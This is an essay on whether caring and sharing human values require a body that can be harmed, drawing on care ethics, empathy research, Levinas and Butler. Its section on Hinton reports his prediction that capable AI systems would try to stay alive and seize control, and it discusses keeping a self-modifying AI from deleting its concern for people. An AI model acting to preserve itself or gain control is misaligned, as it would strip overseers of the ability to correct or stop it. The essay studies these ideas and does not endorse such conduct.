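# Does caring about others require a body that can suffer? Vulnerability, empathy and human values in AI

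## What does it mean to say that caring needs a body that can be hurt?

A being is vulnerable if it can be harmed, including in ways that weaken its ability to look after itself. Some philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists think that concern for others depends on vulnerability. On this view, people care about one another because they have bodies that can burn, starve, get sick and die. A computer program has no such body, so some researchers conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot care about people or share their values. A few of them want to build vulnerable machines.

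The idea has several sources. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, starts from people's dependence on one another's help. Theorists of embodied simulation think that we understand other people's feelings by reusing the brain and body processes behind our own. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traces feeling to homeostasis, the process of keeping the body's internal state within the limits it needs to function. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger treated care as the basic structure of human life and tied it to the prospect of death. The American philosopher John Haugeland drew on Heidegger when he wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) takes up Haugeland's line.

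### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. To care about others is, at least in part, to have certain feelings about what happens to them.
2. Only a being with a body that can be harmed has those feelings.
3. Present AI systems have no such body.
4. So present AI systems cannot care about anyone.
5. A being that cannot care about people cannot share human values.
6. So present AI systems cannot share human values.

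*Processed Empathy*, a 2026 workshop paper on chatbot companions by O'Driscoll and Dechant, argues almost as a syllogism that AI companions cannot suffer or die and therefore cannot care in the sense that therapy requires. It borrows an analogy from Bekkers and Ciaunica, in which a computer can calculate the humidity and pressure of a rainstorm perfectly without ever getting wet. Writers often leave out the claim that sharing human values requires caring, but without that claim the argument stops at step 4.

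Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science Robotics* that artificially vulnerable AI is necessary to protect people. They object that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on reading emotions and performing the right response, which they think promotes sociopathic behaviour. Damasio, a co-author, says in an interview with Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must plan and behave as though harm to others were happening to itself. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) accepts that a robot may need real feeling before it can really feel sorry, but warns that building such a robot could amount to inflicting pain on it and could give it a survival instinct.

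Rousse rejects the premise that care is a feeling. He describes it as a set of skills that people can cultivate, such as staying open to new concerns, putting them into words, and committing oneself without guarantees. But if commitment means putting oneself at risk, one can still ask what a being that cannot be harmed would be risking.

### Which feelings?

Suppose a nurse unwraps a towel from a cook's hand and finds a blistering burn. She will probably respond in several ways at once.

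She works out from the blisters and the way he holds his wrist that he is in severe pain. This is cognitive empathy, working out what someone else feels, and it doesn't require her to feel anything. Her own palm may also seem to hurt. If she comes to feel something like his pain because he feels it, she has affective empathy. She wants the pain to stop for his sake, which is empathic concern (many writers call it sympathy). She may also feel queasy. This is personal distress, her own discomfort at his suffering, and she could relieve it either by dressing the wound or by leaving the room.

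*Empathy and psychopathology in children and adolescents* counts concern for others as part of affective empathy, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry separates concern from shared feeling. The distinction matters here because the encyclopedia describes the link between the two as contingent. Concern may need no matching emotion, since a detached recognition that somebody is suffering might be enough. Shared feeling can also overwhelm a person so badly that she has no attention left for the sufferer. A nurse with thirty years on a burns ward may feel nothing in her own palm when she sees a cook's burned one, and still care a great deal about the cook.

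The psychologist Daniel Batson ran experiments to test whether people who feel concern for someone help for that person's sake. His subjects watched someone receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson raised concern in some of them, for example by asking them to imagine how the victim felt, and he varied how easily they could leave. Someone who helps only to end her own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy, but subjects with high concern tended to stay and help even then. Critics answer that these subjects may have helped to avoid being troubled by bad memories later, or because they felt partly merged with the victim, as the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators suggested. The encyclopedia concludes that Batson made genuine altruism plausible but did not rule out every selfish explanation.

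Batson studied concern, which is different from affective empathy, or feeling a copy of the victim's pain. So if caring means empathic concern, defenders of the argument have to show that concern itself needs a vulnerable body, not just that affective empathy does.

### Three readings of the bodily claim

Some authors think caring needs a body that can be harmed because we learn to care in childhood, through being hurt and tended. *Empathy Between Embodiment and Digital Depersonalization* (Simonič, 2025) traces the root of empathy to the matching of movement, facial expression and voice between infant and caregiver, which requires the caregiver's physical presence. *The Nature of Empathy* (Spaulding, Svetlova and Read) reports that newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, though some researchers attribute this to the unpleasant noise. Concern for the other child appears in the second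 year. When Nichols, Svetlova and Brownell compared reactions to a crying peer, the 12-month-olds were neither interested nor concerned, the 18-month-olds showed more interest, and the 24-month-olds showed the most sympathy and were readiest to help.

However, a one-year-old hurts as easily as a two-year-old. According to Spaulding and her co-authors, the difference is that the older child can tell her own distress from someone else's and is beginning to control her own. Concern may develop from experiences of pain and comfort, but it also requires other abilities. The developmental reading is also about human children, so it leaves open whether another kind of being could come to care in a different way.

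On the constitutive reading, caring partly consists in bodily feeling, so a being without a body that can be hurt would lack caring however it was raised or trained. O'Driscoll and Dechant hold a view of this kind. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian study of machine learning, takes a similar view but bases it on death rather than pain. It argues that a model does not die, so it has no finitude in Heidegger's sense and therefore no care. The study presents this as an account of what kind of thing a model is, and leaves particular failures to be explained statistically.

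This is the most sweeping of the three readings, and it is very hard to test. If the definition of care includes bodily feeling, nothing an AI system did could count as evidence that it cares. A defender needs an independent reason for adopting that definition, because otherwise the conclusion is only about what the word "care" means.

On the epistemic reading, only a being that can be hurt knows what harm is. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that people understand the effects of their actions because they feel them, whereas an ethical system that an AI developed would have no grounding in physical reality and would prove unreliable over time. This reading at least predicts that a being without pain will misjudge harm. But it confuses knowing what an injury feels like with knowing how bad it is and what will help. A nurse who has never been burned may not know what a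 cook's burn feels like, but she can know that it hurts, roughly how much, and what will make it worse or ease it. Most of what the cook needs from her depends on this practical knowledge.

### Necessary, or enough?

A vulnerable body is necessary for caring if nothing can care without one, and sufficient if having one is enough to make a being care. People who want to build vulnerable machines need to show that vulnerability is close to sufficient, or at least that it helps to bring care about. An argument that vulnerability is necessary doesn't show either of these.

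The clearest evidence that caring does not need a body that can be hurt would be a being that cares but cannot be harmed. No undisputed example exists, since every creature we confidently credit with caring is alive, so researchers look at partial cases. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, have never felt ordinary physical pain. If they show concern for others in pain, then concern does not require having felt it, and if they also judge the severity of that pain well, the epistemic reading is much weaker. But these people still suffer burns and broken bones, and they can be lonely or afraid. Their concern would therefore be evidence against claims about pain, but not against claims about vulnerability in general.

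An AI system that judged harm accurately in unfamiliar situations would also be evidence against the epistemic reading, but hardly any evidence against the constitutive one.

The claim that a vulnerable body is sufficient for caring is much easier to refute, because any being that can be hurt and doesn't care is a counterexample. People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and weak guilt, have bodies as fragile as anyone's. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) also cites experiments in which simulated agents had to maintain their own internal states to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's state didn't help it. They helped only when the partner's need was included in their own drive, the number that measures how far an agent's internal state is from where it should be.

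A vulnerable being can care about bad things as well as good ones. Rousse calls caring in itself morally neutral, since a drug cartel cares about its operation just as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. He says ethical care also requires, among other things, accountability, reciprocity and respect for others' autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that people empathise more readily with those who are near, attractive or members of their own group, and concludes that empathy alone does not keep anyone reliably moral.

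Ordinary cases show that a vulnerable body is not enough for caring about others. The claim still worth defending is that vulnerability is one of several ingredients of caring.

### What sharing human values can mean

A machine might share human values in one sense and lack them in another. It might judge as people do, giving the same answer most people would if asked whether a clinic may leave the cook waiting while the staff finish their paperwork. It might act as people would want, moving him to the top of the waiting list when it runs the list. Or it might care about people for their own sake, and move him up because his pain matters to it.

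Judging as people do seems to depend least on a body. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models pick up human values from human writing along with everything else they learn, but lack the vulnerability that feeling and suffering require. He thinks the real difficulty is getting them to apply ethical values intelligently once they have learned them. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) describes a more demanding standard, strong alignment, which requires understanding what people intend and what their actions will cause, so that a system can recognise a threat to a human value when it meets one. Weak alignment means giving statistically satisfying answers in a number of common situations. The paper expresses doubt that current methods achieve strong alignment, and reports that the words closest to certain value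 terms inside language models differ from the ones people associate with them. Yet it allows that the necessary abilities might be unlike human ones, and its definition of strong alignment does not require pain or a body.

A system can benefit people without caring about them for their own sake. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that developers can program a system to benefit its users without asking for anything in return, but that the system has no intrinsic motivation to benefit them, let alone to do so for their own sake.

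If the argument from vulnerability is sound, it shows that AI lacks this kind of caring. To reach a conclusion about judgement and conduct, it needs the further claim that both will eventually fail in a system that does not care. That claim has some merit. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, points out in Crable's article that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harmful things nobody anticipated, and a being that cared might catch some of them. But this is an empirical claim about reliability, and people who care are not always reliable either, as when a loving relative puts butter on the cook's burn.

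### Which bodies AI systems have

A language model is a program that runs on computers in a data centre, and some authors count this hardware as a body. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) lists interfaces, servers, training data and energy grids as the bodies of AI systems. Following the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke, who distinguishes several kinds of embodiment, it also says that chatbots are socially embodied because they interact with users over long periods. No AI is disembodied in so broad a sense. But a language model does not ordinarily have to keep its servers cool or find its own electricity, and if one machine burns out, another can run the same model. It is fair to call such a system "disembodied" if the word means that it has no body it must keep in working order.

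Engineers also use such models to control robots, which sense and act through cameras, wheels and arms. These robots are embodied, but they may not be vulnerable. An arm bolted to a factory floor, with mains power and a maintenance crew, has to do very little to keep itself running, whereas a rover may have to reach its charger before its battery runs out.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and their co-authors define a terminal state as one from which an agent can do nothing further. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes in its sensors, its moving parts or the rule that selects its actions make such a state more likely. It is mortal if it faces terminal states from which no outside reset brings it back. Suppose a delivery robot copies its software to a server every night. A cracked camera makes the robot more likely to fall down a flight of stairs, so it is vulnerable to that damage. If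 a lorry crushes it, the operator can load last night's copy into a new machine, and the robot resumes its rounds with one day's memory missing. Damage need not stop the robot permanently, so it is only partly vulnerable. One might reply that the restored machine is a replacement and that the robot under the lorry did come to an end. That depends on whether a copy counts as the same agent, which the engineering does not settle.

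## Why do care ethicists ground morality in dependency?

Everyone begins life unable to survive without someone else's care, and illness, disability or old age makes most people dependent again. Care ethicists object that moral philosophy treats these periods as exceptions and usually focuses on healthy adults who make agreements with each other. They would rather start with the relationship between a parent and an infant, or a nurse and a patient.

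Care ethics took shape with *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan's response to Lawrence Kohlberg, who ranked people's moral reasoning on a scale with universal principles of justice at the top. In the studies she discusses, children heard about Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford, and said whether he should steal it. Jake, aged eleven, said yes, because a life is worth more than money. Amy, also eleven, wanted Heinz to borrow the money or talk to the druggist, and pointed out that if he went to jail his wife might fall ill again. Kohlberg's scale placed Amy a full stage below Jake. Gilligan thought Amy was working on a different problem, how to keep the people in the story from hurting or losing one another. Gilligan describes an ethic of justice as starting from equal treatment and an ethic of care as starting from the idea that nobody should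 get hurt.

Gilligan associated care-based reasoning with women. Sara Jaffee and Janet Shibley Hyde pooled the later studies in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000) and found only small differences between the sexes, but the contrast between care and justice does not depend on who does the reasoning.

### What carers do

In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher Nel Noddings describes caring from the carer's point of view. The carer first gives the other person her full attention and takes in his situation as he sees it, which Noddings calls engrossment. She then puts her energy into his aims instead of her own, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. For example, a nurse treating a cook's burned hand notices that he is also worried about his job, and she works towards what he needs. Noddings adds that caring is incomplete unless the other person receives it in some way.

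Joan Tronto, a political theorist, divides care into four phases in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), each with its own virtue. The phases are noticing a need (attentiveness), taking on the task of meeting it (responsibility), doing the hands-on work (competence), and finding out how the person has responded (responsiveness). A health minister, a ward manager and a nurse may each do a different part. Tronto says carers should listen to what the person they care for asks for, rather than simply imagine themselves in that person's place, since he or she may want something else.

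Roberts (2023), in *Taking Embodiment Seriously in Ethics and Political Philosophy*, gives the example of type 1 diabetes. Patients have to adjust their insulin to their blood glucose and up to 42 other factors, including meals, exercise and illness, and people without the condition rarely realise how much work this takes. Roberts recommends inquiring into patients' lives. People without diabetes can learn what managing the condition involves this way, which bears on the claim that only those who can be hurt know what harm is.

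In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, writes about dependency work, the work of looking after people who cannot look after themselves. A person who does it full time has less chance to earn a living or defend her own interests, so she comes to depend on others. Kittay argues that society owes support to people who do this work. She calls the principle *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother while the mother looks after the baby.

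### Kinds of vulnerability

The legal theorist Martha Fineman applies a similar idea to politics. She argues that vulnerability is universal because everyone has a body, and criticizes existing institutions for relying on "myths of autonomy and independence". As Breuer (2020) explains in *Towards a Vulnerability-Centred Phenomenological Ethics*, Fineman proposes a "responsive state" that helps people become resilient.

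But if everyone is vulnerable, the word doesn't identify the people who most need help. *Vulnerability* (2014), edited by Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, therefore sorts vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, and includes hunger, illness and the need for other people. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. S. Kay Toombs, a philosopher with multiple sclerosis whom Roberts cites, points out that a wheelchair user may need help reaching high shelves in a shop, which lower shelves would make unnecessary.

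The editors call situational vulnerability pathogenic when it arises from injustice or abuse, or from help that makes matters worse. Toombs reports that when she is in her wheelchair, strangers ask her husband what she would like to drink. They may mean well, but they leave her with less control over her own life.

### Partiality, exploitation and the step from need to duty

Critics say care ethics favours whoever happens to be close. In 1984 Noddings wrote that she had no obligation to care for starving children far away, because she could not complete the caring without abandoning people she already looked after. Many readers found this unacceptable, and in *Starting at Home* (2002) she gave concern for distant strangers a larger place, as a foundation for justice.

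Robert Goodin, a political theorist outside the care tradition, has a more thorough answer in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argues that parents, doctors and friends have special duties because the interests of a child or a patient, for example, are vulnerable to what these particular people do, and not, as people usually suppose, because they took the duties on. Strangers, foreigners and future generations can be vulnerable to our actions too, so the same reasoning covers them. Roberts also notes that theorists have restated the insights of care ethics as general principles, which removes much of the supposed conflict with impartial morality.

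A second complaint is that the ethics of care exploits carers. In 1990, Claudia Card and Sarah Hoagland objected that Noddings's carer gets little in return, and that an ethics modelled on mothering could keep women in harmful relationships. Gilligan had already described mature care as including care for oneself, and Kittay's *doulia* makes other people responsible for the carer's welfare. Tronto adds that the powerful often hand care work to the poor and then ignore it. All these replies concern carers who can be worn out. A machine might need such protection if engineers had made it vulnerable, but not if nothing could harm it.

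Another objection is that dependency alone does not create a duty. A slave-owner may depend on the people he enslaves for every meal, but this gives him no claim on their labour. Noddings replies that her obligation comes from the value she places on caring relationships, not from dependency alone. She came to value these relationships by living in them.

In *The Heart of Justice* (2007), Daniel Engster argues that we all survived childhood by claiming care from others, and so implied that capable people ought to care for those in need. It would then be inconsistent, he says, to reject that principle when others need care from us. A critic could object that a baby's cry doesn't imply any principle. The argument also has an odd consequence for machines, since a being that had never claimed care from anyone could consistently refuse to give it.

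### Whose vulnerability creates the duty?

If a duty to care arises from the weakness of the person who needs help, a carer that cannot be harmed may have that duty like anyone else. Only an account that requires carers to have been dependent themselves gives a reason to exclude such a carer.

| Author | Where the duty comes from | Does the carer need a history of dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Gilligan | The harm that others may suffer, seen within relationships of mutual dependence | Not for the duty itself |
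| Tronto | A need that someone notices and is able to meet | No |
| Goodin | The other person's vulnerability to one's own choices | No |
| Fineman | The vulnerability that all embodied people share | No; the duty falls mainly on the state |
| Kittay | The dependent person's need, and for society also the care its members once received | For the duty of *doulia* |
| MacIntyre | The other person's need, and the debt each of us owes for past care | For the debt |
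| Noddings | The value the carer places on caring, which grows from caring and being cared for | Largely |
| Engster | The carer's own past claims on others | Yes |

Goodin's account would give an invulnerable carer more duties than a vulnerable one. The more completely people's lives depended on what a powerful AI did, the more it would owe them.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) argues that philosophers have concentrated on the virtues of independent reasoners and need to add the "virtues of acknowledged dependence". One of these is "just generosity", which means giving what the other person needs without calculating a return. Another is *misericordia*, a term he takes from Thomas Aquinas for a charity that reaches strangers as well as one's own community. The virtues also include those of receiving, which Breuer lists as gratitude and forbearance towards an inadequate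 giver. MacIntyre's giver decides what to give by how great the other person's need is, but she is also repaying what parents and teachers once gave her, often to quite different people.

Even the accounts based on the carer's past do not require her to be vulnerable now. Someone who grew up dependent and then became impossible to hurt would still owe the debt that MacIntyre describes.

### What would a god need generosity for?

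The best case that a carer must be vulnerable goes back to Aristotle. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks which virtuous acts the gods could perform. He thinks they would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. They have no dangers to face with courage and no bad appetites to restrain, so he concludes that they spend their time in contemplation. Martha Nussbaum develops this idea in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She argues that the human virtues respond to limits such as death and scarcity, and lose their point for beings without those limits; gods who cannot starve, for example, hardly need to divide food fairly.

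Aristotle also says in the *Rhetoric* that people pity misfortunes they think could befall them or someone close to them, and that those who believe themselves beyond harm feel no pity. If he is right, an invulnerable being might see that the cook's hand is burned and not be moved by it.

But the gods in the *Ethics* seem to deal only with one another. A god in a kitchen with the injured cook would have an occasion for generosity, because the cook needs help. Nussbaum herself, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), allows that a god who knew everything and loved people could care intensely about their suffering without thinking of any risk to itself. She thinks human beings usually need the thought that "this could happen to me" to feel compassion. Aquinas likewise held that God takes pity on people through love alone.

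According to Quepons (2019) in *Horizons of Vulnerability and the Problem of Human Dignity*, Nussbaum and the Mexican philosopher Luis Villoro both trace values to our precarious condition, or to the possibility of losing something we care about. The loss need not be bodily, though. In the *Iliad*, the sea goddess Thetis cannot die, but she can be hurt because she loves her mortal son Achilles, and she grieves for him. On this reading, caring itself makes the carer vulnerable, so a carer would not first need a body that could be injured.

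Noddings's version concerns how people care for others when they don't feel inclined to. Most of the time a mother gets up for a crying baby without having to persuade herself, which Noddings calls natural caring. When she badly wants to stay in bed, memories of her best moments of caring and being cared for can make her feel that she must get up. A being that had never needed anything would have no memory of anyone meeting its needs. This is a plausible account of how people keep caring, and it gives some reason to doubt a carer without such a past. But Noddings also counts memories of caring for others, which a being could have without ever having been weak, and she does not show that nothing else could sustain care.

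### Hinton's artificial mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI to care about people even when it is far more powerful than they are. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that capable AI systems would try to stay alive and gain control, and that people would not be able to keep them submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He said most AI systems with these instincts would not want to remove them "because they don't want us to die", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*.

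Hinton's proposal does not require the AI to be as fragile as the people it looks after. A human mother is also vulnerable, and was once a baby herself, but his analogy uses only her strength and concern. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton admitted at the conference that he did not know how to build such an AI.

Hinton returned to the idea several times in 2026. In a Toronto talk covered by BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said that AI systems must care more about us than about themselves. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October, he considered an AI that could rewrite its own code. He said a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser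 como una madre*, reports his conclusion that designers should make AI unwilling to delete its own concern. Noddings's tired mother relies on memory at such a moment rather than, like Hinton's, on wanting to remain the kind of being that cares.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a mother's care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie, which reports his criticism, adds that a machine simulating care might stop when its incentives changed, and that the idea of a universal maternal instinct is doubtful. Thagard's objection is strong against the hope of copying a mother's brain into software but weaker against Hinton's broader aim, because a different mechanism might produce lasting concern for people. Nobody has yet shown that one does.

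Other critics dislike the role the proposal gives humanity. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li told CNN that it was the wrong framing, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her concern about dignity also applies to a slide Hinton showed in Toronto, describing an AI mother as wanting people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, prefers collaborative relationships between people and AI to any attempt to instil values.

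Babies grow up, and Rousse draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to run their own life. He also discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI could spoil people and make them passive. Care that left people unable to manage without it would create what Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds call pathogenic vulnerability. An AI mother could avoid this if she cared about her children's independence as well as their survival, so the objection applies more to a bad version of the proposal than to the whole idea.

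Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. He tested this idea in small simulated worlds. In one, people become thirsty, and a "child" network can bring them water, replace poisoned water, or earn a reward on its own task. During training, a "mother" network stops harmful actions and carries out the right one instead. The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable its consequences are for the person affected. Once the mother is removed, the child may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring action if none does.

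The scores account for an action's later consequences. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain before the deadline, the child would harm nobody immediately by continuing its own task, but it would then have too little time to help safely, so the rule permits only replacing the water. Balogh uses a strict veto because, if the care score only multiplied the child's own valuation of an action, a large enough reward could outweigh it. In an experiment on bringing water and choosing words, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

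This answers part of the worry about changing incentives, but only in tiny worlds whose designer has defined harm in advance and protected the veto from later learning. Balogh does not establish in general whether the child would choose to keep the veto, and Hinton's argument about mothers depends on its doing so. The child also doesn't get the upbringing Noddings has in mind, because its mother corrects it on other people's behalf and it never needs anything she provides.

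## Can a machine feel the demand that another's vulnerability makes?

Care ethicists give reasons why a carer ought to help, such as her ability to meet a need or what she owes for care she once received. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas thought that obligation comes before any such reason. In his view, when another person faces us, we are already obliged to respond. Levinas spent most of the Second World War as a prisoner of the Germans, and the Nazis and their collaborators murdered much of his family. Perpich (2025), in *Ethics as the Task of Being Human*, reads him as asking what ethics could still mean after reason and natural compassion had failed so badly.

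### What Levinas means by the face

In *Ethics and the Face*, a section of *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas calls what obliges us "the face". He doesn't mean a person's features. In a passage from the University of Texas at Austin's *Levinas Quotations*, he says we usually meet people in a role, such as a professor or somebody's son, along with the details in their passport. The face has its meaning without any of that. A cook who holds out a burned hand may be an employee and a difficult colleague, but to the nurse he is first of all someone exposed to her who needs her to respond.

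Even a person's back can be a face in this sense. Levinas discusses a scene in Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate* in which relatives of political prisoners queue for news at the Lubyanka, the secret police headquarters in Moscow. Each can see only the backs of the people in front, and one woman reads their anguish in their necks and raised shoulders.

Killing someone is physically easy, since a bullet only has to reach the heart. Levinas thinks the victim still resists in a non-physical way, through the command "you shall not commit murder". He knows that people disobey it, and calls murder the most banal incident in human history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, the command belongs to the relation between the two people, whether or not the other person has ordered anything.

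The command covers neglect as well as violence. Levinas quotes Rabbi Yochanan's teaching that leaving people without food is a fault that no circumstance lessens, even when unintended. In the dialogue *Responsibility in the Face of the Other*, Levinas adds that the other person asks me not to let him die alone.

This responsibility is also one-sided. Levinas's examples are the stranger, the widow and the orphan, and what they might do for me in return doesn't affect what I owe them. Bernhard Waldenfels, a later German phenomenologist, found this too one-sided and, as Breuer reports, based his own ethics of response on mutual trust. The nurse would owe the cook everything if he were the only other person in the world, but other patients are waiting in the corridor, so in practice she has to compare their claims. Perpich notes that Levinas treats this comparison as political, and that his ethics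 provides no algorithm for it.

### The one who gives bread

*Totality and Infinity* mostly describes the person who makes the demand. In his second major book, *Otherwise than Being* (1974), Levinas asks what someone must be like to be affected by a demand, and answers that she must be vulnerable. In passages that Perpich quotes, he describes the living body as "a possibility of pain" and says that subjectivity, being a self at all, is vulnerability. He complains that philosophers have modelled being affected on sight, in which an eye receives information about a distant object, and he would rather start from touch. Something that touches my skin affects me before I have formed any view about it, and he thinks other people's suffering affects us in much the same way.

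Levinas's recurring example of responsibility is giving someone the bread from one's own mouth. The giver was hungry and enjoying the bread, so giving it away is a sacrifice. *Having Been Born* (Djursaa, 2025) quotes his remark that the self is "incarnated in order to offer itself, to suffer and to give". Levinas also writes that only a subject that eats can be for another, and that being for another makes sense only among creatures of flesh and blood.

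Levinas's account supports a serious argument that computers cannot feel the demand that another's vulnerability makes, though he was not writing about them. Suppose the cook describes his burn to a chatbot, which correctly advises him to hold his hand under cool running water. The chatbot has received information about an injury, but nothing has touched it, and it has given up nothing that it needed. On Levinas's account, it has been useful to the cook without answering him, because it was never exposed to him.

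Levinas gives no support to the cruder argument that AI is too unlike us to have obligations to us. He denies that people are brothers because they resemble one another. He thinks two beings that merely belonged to the same kind would not be separate enough for one to oblige the other. Perpich agrees that recognising someone's humanity doesn't mean noticing a shared capacity such as reason.

This doesn't defeat the argument from flesh, because that argument sets a condition on the one who responds and doesn't require the two parties to be alike. A Martian that ate and bled might meet the condition. But Levinas hardly defends it. Perpich admits that his interpreters must either turn his claims into an ordinary argument, which goes against much of what he says, or repeat them as if they could become self-evident. She also says that his comparison of the self to a mother arguably assumes the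 responsibility that he then claims to find. Djursaa objects that the comparison relies on and reinforces the old expectation that mothers sacrifice themselves.

Even if Levinas describes human beings accurately, it doesn't follow that nothing else could be open to another's need. If a rover with a low battery used its charge to start a stranded rover, it would give up something it needed to keep going, like the person who gave up her bread. Levinas could reply that she was enjoying her meal, whereas the rover doesn't enjoy electricity. That seems fair, but it changes the requirement from being vulnerable to feeling something, and a robot wouldn't meet that requirement just because it could run down or break.

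Djursaa moves from the maternal image to the fact that each of us came from the body of another person, who breathed for us before we could breathe for ourselves. She thinks the body keeps a trace of this, so nobody was ever the self-sufficient subject that philosophers imagined. A machine has no such beginning, but Djursaa's account is about how human bodies are bound up with one another, and she deliberately plays down the ethical side of Levinas. Birth may explain how people become open to each other, but there could be other ways to become open to others.

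### Butler on whose death counts as a loss

The American philosopher Judith Butler took up Levinas in *Precarious Life* (2004), a book of essays responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the wars that followed. For Butler, responding to a face means being alert to how precarious another life is. *Frames of War* (2009) separates precariousness from precarity. Precariousness belongs to every living body, since anyone can die by violence or accident and nobody stays alive without support from other people and, as Breuer notes, from infrastructure. Precarity is the unequal exposure to these dangers that politics produces. A woman in a city under bombardment and a woman who lives beside a good hospital have equally fragile bodies, but the first is much more likely to die of a wound.

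Butler's third term is grievability. A life is grievable if its loss would count as a loss. This matters while a person is alive because people tend to protect those they would mourn. *Precarious Life* gives the example of a Palestinian American who sent the *San Francisco Chronicle* obituaries for two Palestinian families whom Israeli troops had killed. The newspaper asked for proof of death. Its staff said it could accept memorial notices instead, but it then rejected those too, saying it did not want to offend anyone.

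Butler's account of grief suggests another argument against machines. A woman whose husband dies may feel that she no longer knows who she is. Butler treats this as evidence that our ties to others are part of us. We also depended on other people before we could choose any of them. If so, a being that no death could affect in this way would lack the ties that make people answerable to one another, even if it recorded every death in a war correctly.

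This argument is stronger than one about pain, since it would apply even to an AI that judged injuries perfectly. But it requires only that a being can lose someone, not that the being is mortal, since even the immortal Thetis grieves for her son Achilles.

Butler's own cases also show that having a body doesn't ensure that someone will respond to others' vulnerability. The newspaper's staff were as mortal as the families in the obituaries. *Frames of War* adds that seeing how easily other people can be hurt sometimes makes an onlooker want to destroy them. How people respond depends largely on what Butler calls frames, the pictures and stories through which a war reaches those who are not in it. Breuer similarly thinks the media reduce refugees to a mere code, so that viewers no longer respond to them as persons. If people with bodies regularly fail to grieve for others, giving a machine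 a body would not ensure that it responded to them. Leaving the body out would not solve the problem either, since a language model trained on newspapers might also learn whose deaths they omit.

A defender of the bodily view can answer that these people felt the demand and refused it, whereas a machine would never feel it. Perpich contrasts Cain with the moon, which owes nothing to the earth. When Cain asks whether he is his brother's keeper, she says, the question cannot be sincere, because anyone who can ask it already understands what owing is. The newspaper's changing explanations look more like Cain's question, since people seldom make excuses when they feel no claim on them. So Butler's cases show that a body is not enough, but they don't show that it is unnecessary.

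It is hard to say whether an AI system can feel this demand and refuse it, like Cain, or cannot feel it at all, like the moon. A chatbot can produce an excuse or an apology, but it learned to do so from people's writing, so its words alone are weak evidence either way.

### Machines that make demands on us

Philosophers of technology have more often asked whether a machine can make a demand on us than whether it can feel the demands we make. These questions are separate, because a robot might lead people to protect it without feeling anything for them, and an AI might conceivably respond to human suffering even if nobody owed it anything.

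In *Robot Rights* (2018), the American philosopher of technology David Gunkel uses Levinas to rethink the first possibility. He argues that we meet others and respond to them before we know what goes on inside them, so a robot's moral standing should depend on how we relate to it. This reverses the usual order, in which we first find out what a robot is, for example whether it is conscious or can suffer, and then decide how to treat it. One of his examples is Jibo, a small tabletop robot whose makers advertised it as something between a possession and a family member.

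Levinas would probably have resisted this. In *Totality and Infinity*, he says that destroying things, hunting, and even exterminating living beings does not aim at a face, and in a 1986 interview he said he didn't know whether a snake has one. Gunkel knows this and thinks Levinas's principles reach further than Levinas took them. He has a point, because someone who says that obligation doesn't rest on likeness can't exclude robots merely for being unlike us. But the face in Levinas is exposure to hunger and death. Jibo is exposed to neither, and its manner is appealing because a company designed it that way.

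Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk objected to the whole debate over robot rights in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). They regard robots as tools that people use, sometimes to exploit other people, and want to focus on the people harmed. Butler's notion of grievability lends this objection some support, since a society could easily become fonder of its household robots than of the workers who label data for them.

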